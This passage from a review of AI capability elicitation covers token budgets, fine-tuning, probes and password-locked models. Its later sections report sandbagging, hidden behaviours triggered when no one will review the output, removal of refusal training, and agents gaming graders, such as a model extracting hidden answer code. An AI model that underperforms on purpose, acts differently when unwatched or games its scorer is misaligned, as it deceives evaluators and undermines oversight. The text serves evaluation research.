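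McFadyen and colleagues present the results as cumulative success curves, which show the share of runs that have succeeded by each point in the budget. Let *sᵢ* be the best score that run *i* ever reaches, and κ*ᵢ* the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. Then

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if κ*ᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all runs. Suppose five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. Three of them succeed, after 0.3, 2 and 7 million tokens. One keeps repeating a wrong answer and one runs out of budget. The curve rises to 20% at 0.3 million, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 7 million. A tester with a cap of 1 million would have published a score of 20%.

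To check whether a curve is still rising at the cap, they calculate the growth over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to points per tenfold increase:

*g* = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

If 300 of 500 runs have succeeded by 5 million tokens and 306 by 10 million, the score rises from 60.0% to 61.2%. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens, *g*, is therefore 1.2/log₁₀(2), or about 4 percentage points. The paper treats a *g* below 1 as weak remaining growth.

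By this measure, all six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks. But the threshold is very low for tests of this size. With five runs on each of 86 Terminal-Bench tasks, two late successes out of 430 runs are enough to cross it. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks here, so one late success gives a *g* of 5.5. The finding that newer models keep improving on FrontierMath while older ones level off could depend on a few runs.

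Reading a low-budget score off a long run also assumes that the model would have behaved the same way under a low cap. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), which tested open models on small program repairs, provides some support for this. Enforcing a cap changed the results, but telling the agent about the cap had no effect beyond that of adding any sentence to the prompt. More capable agents might plan around a limit they know about, and then the curve would understate their scores at low budgets.

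### What the larger budgets added

The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical published budget and the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
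| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Averaged over both conditions, the gains are about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, 1.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The two large gains have a reported spread of 10 to 11 points either way.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are easy to misread because they are measured from estimated token counts. Terminal-Bench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have used by each limit. For Terminal-Bench, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the gain from the top of that range. The top corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median Terminal-Bench task allows only 15 minutes. Typical leaderboard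 runs therefore stop much earlier than the table suggests, which fits with the many timeouts Buchanan and colleagues found.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports a much larger effect. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. Most of the improvement comes between 1 million tokens and the upper end of the typical range, and little comes after that.

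The post's percentages are probably relative increases rather than percentage points. It gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens, but the paper's average gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens is 12 points. If the software figure is also relative, the average score rose from roughly 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

More tokens helped most where a model could check its work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, though McFadyen and colleagues note that another scaffold might still have produced gains there. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, over 90% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, rather than because it ran out of tokens. Only Terminal-Bench had many runs that used up all their tokens.

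Scores on cybersecurity tasks kept rising for longer as the budget grew. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on simulated network attacks, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off.

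When scores grow logarithmically with compute, the budget needed for further gains rises quickly. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the budget. If the trend held, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's actual runs with a 50-million-token cap still cost only around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a determined attacker could easily pay for many.

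Returns may also diminish within a long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but after a certain point they improved no faster than if the agents had used the tokens for independent attempts.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law:

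tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. As the budget grows, models can finish longer tasks, so the success rate across a set of tasks can rise smoothly even though each task needs its own minimum number of tokens. The Last Ones, for example, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

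AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise much faster than AISI's own power law, under which a task 60 times as long should need at most 60 times as many tokens. The rule of thumb gives an hour-long task about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so it is too loose for choosing a budget.

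The fitted exponent has problems too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that the success using the least compute exists only for tasks that some model has solved. Long tasks that would have needed more than the cap are missing, which makes the relationship look flatter than it is. But models solve short tasks more often, and the best of many successes is likely to use less compute than the best of a few, which makes the relationship look steeper. It's hard to tell which bias is larger.

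Other studies found a similar trend with a lot of scatter. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimated an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak link between human difficulty ratings and token use on SWE-bench. About 7% of tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to the budget for a whole set of tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict how many tokens a single task will use.

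### How the budget changes time horizons

Budgets have a large effect on time horizons because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI calculates these horizons for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In its July post, the horizon at the current frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

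Among models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller one.

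These high-budget estimates are much less certain than the low-budget ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks are 8 hours or longer, and few of those have measured human times. A 14-hour horizon therefore extrapolates beyond the longest task. AISI kept the 2.5-million cap partly because models succeeded so often without it that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". The July estimates use a penalised statistical fit, which keeps them finite but makes them depend partly on the penalty. This uncertainty also affects the faster trend, because the newest models have the longest horizons and strongly influence the slope.

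Even at the low budget, the estimates depend on more than the longest tasks. In AISI's May post, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six. This is surprising if the frontier horizon at that budget is only 2 hours. The July analysis may have used different models, or the models may have failed enough shorter tasks to lower the fitted curve.

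The power law gives a rough check on how much the token budget limits the horizon. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large would let models complete tasks 20^(1/*a*) times as long, which is 20 times for an exponent *a* of 1 and about 70 times for 0.7. The observed increase was sevenfold, so models probably fail many long tasks for other reasons, although the lack of tasks over 12 hours may also have lowered the estimate.

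It is also unclear how widely the faster trend applies. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with the budget once the model had started solving tasks. Newer models improved faster on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the pattern was weak or absent on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but found no consistent trend in the gain per token. When METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget, the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed.

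### Could the high-budget scores be too high?

AISI concludes that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what models can do. This holds for an actor who can spend more and can tell when the model has succeeded. But in the experiment, the models received feedback on whether their answers were correct and credit for the best answer in each run. Many users don't have these advantages.

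The table shows how far each score rose between the first submission and the best one.

| Benchmark | Rise with feedback | Rise without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. With feedback, they eventually reached about 50%, compared with 33% without it. A model that learns its answer is wrong can abandon it and try another, while a model without feedback often repeats the same answer until the run ends. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't work through a list of options.

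The scoring is lenient even in the results without feedback, because a run counts as successful if any of its answers was correct. A model that submits the right answer but ends on a wrong one gets full credit, though a user would probably have taken the last answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a method can score well when any correct sample counts and still do poorly on measures of reliability.

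In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission instead of the best one. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. This can be true only when the last submission is scored, since first submissions on that benchmark scored 12.7 points below the best ones. The paper doesn't give last-submission scores for each benchmark, but its findings about larger budgets and parallel runs reportedly hold under all three scoring rules. A small pilot also suggested that a language model could pick the best submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

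Crediting the best answer also means that a success curve can never fall, which hides any harm from extra computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) constructs tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. A cumulative curve would show such a model levelling off, even if its final answers were getting worse.

Choosing the best of several answers can also make grading errors look like gains. GPT-4o-mini graded Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. In a check against two stronger models on Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so such errors can't explain the gains on that benchmark. It also rejected 12% of correct answers, which would make the scores slightly too low.

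The improvement from resubmitting is more doubtful on HealthBench. The differences between the grader's scores and the stronger models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average because they are about equally likely to be positive or negative, but this applies to the average of all submissions, not to the best one. If three equally good answers had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 0.2 too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller because errors on the same question are partly shared, but some of the improvement is still likely to be noise.

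Splitting the budget among separate runs can raise a score. With ten shorter runs instead of one long one, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where a short run often ended before the model had made much progress. This scoring again leaves out the step of picking an answer, and a HealthBench user with ten different answers would still have to decide which one to trust.

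## What do fine-tuning and internal probes find that prompting misses?

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Training on a handful of worked examples is often enough to recover an ability that researchers have hidden so that ordinary prompts don't elicit it. Internal probes have found correct answers inside models that never produced them in a thousand attempts, but using a probe to choose a model's answers has raised accuracy only slightly. With either method, researchers need controls to show that the ability was already in the model and did not come from the training or the probe.

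### An early estimate of the gap

In March 2024, METR, formerly ARC Evals, estimated how much the same underlying model's score could rise with further work on a test of 195 fairly easy tasks. These included programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions.

A base model comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools. In the same basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points), while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points). OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

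METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also trained a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, give or take 6 points, but METR reported that the increase was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, *z* is 1.8, just short of the threshold for significance. But both agents attempted the same tasks. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, *z* would be 2.6, so the improvement may well have been real.

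METR concluded that testers should not evaluate a model until it has been trained to follow instructions and act as an agent. It also suggested, more tentatively, that dramatic gains are hard to get after that. Both estimates are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably exaggerates the effect of post-training. It also kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents near that level.

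METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain, and reasoning models confirmed this later in 2024 by doing much better at mathematics and programming than the models METR had tested. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The large remaining gap was therefore in post-training, which METR could barely attempt because OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed only training on examples.

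### Hiding an ability on purpose

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit a dangerous ability. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing, or they can fine-tune a model on the task. To check whether fine-tuning recovers a model's full ability, testers need a model whose full ability they already know.

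In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and 80% of the prompts with weak answers contained a false password, so the model had to learn the exact one. A tester without the password sees a weak model, but the researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability.

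They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. For programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a complete solution and is easier to memorise.

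Training on demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. The model can't have learned biology from worked examples in another field, so the training must have unlocked abilities it already had.

Fine-tuning recovered less when the demonstrations were poor. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had elicited Claude 3's abilities in weapons and cybersecurity tests by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from those tests. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people can't write good demonstrations of abilities that exceed their own.

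Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one may use reinforcement learning instead. In one simple version, researchers had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on 64 of the best answers, and repeated the cycle up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It recovered much less in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so training had few successes to reinforce. The method failed when the locked model produced random text.

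### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on two kinds of model organism (models trained to have a known property). The first was an ordinary password-locked model. The second had a lock that was harder to remove because they used circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce unwanted content.

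The prompting methods included worked examples and prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. The paper also tested activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access.

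The difference between tasks matters more for evaluators than the ranking of methods. A prompt that unlocks a model on multiple-choice questions may have no effect when the model has to write a program, so success on an easy format is poor evidence that the same prompt would work on agent tasks.

Prompting has also failed to reveal hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer; one, for example, left out obvious safety warnings. The researchers tried five kinds of prefilling and five prompts that recast the model as a different character. None of these ten methods distinguished the models from matching ones without the hidden behaviour.

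### Does planted hiding resemble the natural kind?

Most models that perform below their ability do so without a password lock. They may misinterpret the format, stop too early or fail to combine what they learned in training. A password lock needs only a simple rule that switches between two ways of answering, and removing that rule may be much easier than fixing these other failures.

Greenblatt and colleagues list two more differences. They had usually trained the hidden skill to a high standard before locking it, so a little fine-tuning could bring it back. The weak answers had also come from a model trained to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. An ordinary model might never produce the behaviour. They conclude that their results are less informative about unintentional failures than about sandbagging, in which a model underperforms deliberately.

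Fine-tuning the locked models on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised their accuracy on two of the four tasks, although it should have kept them weak. This suggests that some of the locks were fragile. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations.

To test whether a deeper lock would resist unlocking, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others got it after learning the whole task. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still not very much. This suggests that unlocking can work even when the lock is present from the start, but both groups still had a password and a clean division between strong and weak answers.

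Planted abilities are more useful for ruling out an elicitation method than for showing that one works. If a method can't unlock an ability that researchers deliberately locked, testers have little reason to rely on it.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning raises a score, the type of training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* against the common view that models only learn to imitate when trained on examples but discover new abilities through reinforcement learning. Examples written by a stronger model can teach something new, and reinforcement learning often just makes a rare good answer common.

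One definition distinguishes elicitation from creation using a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes a behaviour already in this set more reliable, while creation adds a new behaviour to it. The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability.

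The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why such a limit matters. Many methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For two answers *a* and *b*, the ideal result of such training is

log(*q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*)) = log(*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)) + (*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β

where *p* is an answer's probability before training, *q* its probability afterwards, *R* its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would be right 96% of the time. A model that was right once in a billion attempts would still be right only 0.002% of the time, and in practice the training would never encounter the right answer to reward it. A huge rise in a score can therefore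 be pure elicitation.

Accessible support has no sharp edge, since it grows with the budget. Li and Liu offer it as a way to diagnose a gain, without a standard procedure for measuring it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a quantity that testers can calculate. They measure how surprised the model is by each correct answer when it first meets it in training, and subtract how surprised the finished model is by answers to new questions:

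EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information the training put into the model. It is measured in bits because the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

Suppose two models start at chance on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to its final level after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its average excess is 0.75 bits and its EDL is 750 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the first probably only needed to learn what the testers wanted, while the second was learning the subject.

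*Bits That Count*, which studies the same quantity experimentally, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. In its controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

Another way to limit the information is to restrict how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen parameters, or weights. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new subject, but training them may be enough for the model to learn an answer format. A base model that knows the material could fail only because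 its replies are in a format the scorer doesn't accept. Donoway and colleagues warn about this and recommend counting only the words that contain the answer, with formatting removed.

### Controls for a fine-tuned score

The simplest safeguard against teaching a model a new skill during fine-tuning is to use little data, because a few dozen examples usually can't teach a hard skill. This safeguard isn't conclusive, since even one example can rule out many wrong ideas about the task. Donoway and colleagues' measure, EDL, also depends on the training settings, so testers can't compare its values across different training procedures.

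Training on another subject gives stronger evidence that the model already had the knowledge. If demonstrations in mathematics raise a model's score in programming, they can't have supplied the programming knowledge, though they might have taught general habits such as checking an answer. Testers can also train on random answers, which Donoway and colleagues show should give an EDL of about zero because they contain nothing to learn. If the score still rises, something other than the content of the answers raised it, as happened when weak answers partly unlocked the password-locked models.

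Another control is to give the same training to a second model that lacks the ability. Suppose 50 demonstrations raise the tested model's score by 30 points and a weaker model's by 5. The 5 points are a rough measure of how much the demonstrations can teach, and the tested model's other 25 points probably reflect ability it already had. However, a stronger model may also learn faster, so some of those 25 points could still come from the training. The best control is a model of similar size and general ability that never saw the relevant material, but testers rarely have one.

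Kane and colleagues combined several of these controls to look for hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a random fraction of the trainable parameters change. They then divided the resulting behaviour score by the score after unrestricted training. A ratio near 1 means the restriction made little difference, which suggests the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning.

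An earlier large search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. When it could change all of them, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared. Heavy fine-tuning can therefore erase evidence of what a model was like beforehand.

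The comparison between models also worked. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, picked up this behaviour under tighter restrictions than two models without the tendency. Kane and colleagues give the fraction of parameters it needed as 5% in one experiment and 15–25% in another, so the threshold is not precise. These results come from natural tendencies instead of planted ones, so they usefully complement the password experiments. But they concern how readily a model does something that any model could do, and the same fractions may not separate an existing skill from a new one.

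The distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one matters less for some threats than for others. An attacker with stolen weights can do both, and cares mainly about how much effort it takes. Latent abilities are the more urgent concern because a few examples may unlock them, while teaching a difficult skill takes data and expertise that many attackers lack.

### Probabilities instead of answers

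Testers can sometimes bypass the model's answer and read the probabilities it gives to different texts. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with prompting on tests of English. To find out whether a model knows that a plural subject needs a plural verb, a tester can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the tester can quote the words and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Answering that question requires the model to report on the rule as well as know it.

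One study compared prompting with direct measurement of the probabilities models assign to text, using the same items and six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. For example, the direct method counted a model as correct if it gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The prompts asked whether each sentence was good English, or which of the two was better. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The models also did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it asked about one at a time. The further a prompt departed from predicting the next word, the less its results correlated with the direct ones.

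Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Their models are old and small by current standards, and their prompts included no worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap. Hua and colleagues' results with answer options also showed that probabilities aren't always the better measure. Hu and Levy measured the probability of natural English sentences, which pretraining teaches a model to predict, whereas the probability of the letter "B" after a formatted exam question depends much more on the format.

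The method also works only with a short list of possible answers, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model would break into a server. And it requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI removed much of that access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Answers that a model knows but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared prompts, probabilities and probes on a common scale. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Each method then scored every candidate answer. A method's knowledge score, *K*, is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which it scored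 the correct one higher.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by their probability as an answer put the correct one higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each candidate was true, and ranking them by the probability of "True", did so in five. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, did so in all eight.

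Across all questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best method using only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than the other output-based methods, so the models could recognise correct answers better than they could produce them.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples. Some of these cases could be luck, because with only four wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five. The finding is more convincing for questions with many different wrong answers.

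Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the model's answers. The table gives average accuracy for the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Highest-ranked by the probe | 23.7% |
| Highest-ranked by the probe, with the correct answer added | 32.0% |

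The probe beat the model's default answer by 2.5 points and the most probable sample by 1.4. The score rose to 32.0% only when researchers supplied the answer. That score measures what the model could recognise, and nobody could obtain it from the model without already knowing the facts. A tester who reported the 40% gap as an elicitation gap would greatly overstate what a user could gain.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples from about 2,000 other questions, while the output-based methods had no training. Fine-tuning the model on the same data to judge answers might close part of the gap.

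### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a small learning system, so its success might come from its own training instead of from information in the model. With enough flexibility and examples, it could learn to label words as nouns or verbs from almost any description of the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They give each kind of word a random label and train the same probe to predict it. The random labels have no linguistic meaning, so any success should be the probe's own work. The probe's selectivity is

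selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on random labels, it can learn almost any labels, so the 95% is little evidence about the model. The same result would be much more informative if the probe scored only 50% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

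Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) proposed a different kind of probe and found that it reached 74% on a random-label task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. By the usual standard, that gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a model's activations can still be useful for a control task even though its labels are random. If the activations identify each word clearly, a probe can attach any label to it, so a high control score may reflect rich activations as well as a powerful probe.

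A control probe should be able to use the same shortcuts as the real probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a model's written reasoning to see whether they would help it answer correctly without reasoning. They trained probes to predict which states would work. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

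The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues' result than against probes for grammar. Their probe was linear, and they kept the test facts out of its training data. A probe can't learn who wrote one book from examples of who wrote two thousand others. Their probe could still have learned general signs of a plausible answer, such as a name that suits the author's country, and a control with shuffled labels would not detect that. A better control would be a second model that never learned the facts. If a probe trained on that model ranked the answers equally well, plausibility alone could explain the original result.

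## Can the model's own behaviour push a score down or up?

A model can lower its own score by refusing a task, stopping too early or deliberately underperforming. It can raise its score by exploiting the scoring software, finding the answers online or reciting answers from its training data. Cheating has had the largest effect so far. One recent model's time horizon is about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Researchers have mostly seen deliberate underperformance in experiments designed to produce it, but they have no reliable way to detect it.

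### Refusals and early stopping

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm, and tests of dangerous abilities consist largely of such requests. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score of 40% is accurate for the product ordinary users get, but without the refusals it might solve between 40 and 70 tasks.

Evaluators therefore ask developers for a version without refusal training. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Such a version is closer to what a determined actor could use, since someone with stolen weights could train the refusals away.

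Evaluators who can't get this version may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is withholding it. If they have the weights, they can try to remove the refusals themselves, but this may damage the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an AISI-led study, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most capability tests also fell.

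A model version that never refuses can still withhold an ability by giving weak answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against explicit refusals alone might teach a model to do this. Such withholding is harder to detect than refusals, which evaluators can easily count in a transcript, because a weak answer looks like a lack of skill.

Early stopping is usually visible too. In experiments described earlier, agents declared tasks complete with most of their budget unused, or ended a run by offering further help. A model can also lose points by working until its tokens run out and never submitting anything. METR's scaffold reminds the model to submit when its budget is nearly gone, which noticeably raises some models' scores.

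### Three ways to count cheating

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, distinguishes two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. In CAISI's logs, some models crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and others wrote code to suit particular tests. Agents have many opportunities to cheat because they can run programs and often search the web.

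In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
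| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules, given that it sometimes breaks them |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Tasks the model completes in the runs where it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Tasks for which the model gets the scorer to accept its result |

A company that wants working software should use the first estimate, because a program that only fools the tests is no use to it. The last estimate combines ordinary skill with skill at finding flaws in METR's tasks, so it would matter to someone who plans to use a similar scorer, for example to reward a model in training.

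Most readers want to know how well the model would do if it couldn't cheat, and none of these figures measures that. METR normally gives a model six runs at each task. A model might solve a task honestly once, fail honestly once and cheat successfully four times. Its success rate is then 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating runs are discarded. Without the option to cheat, it might have succeeded in anywhere from one to five of the six runs.

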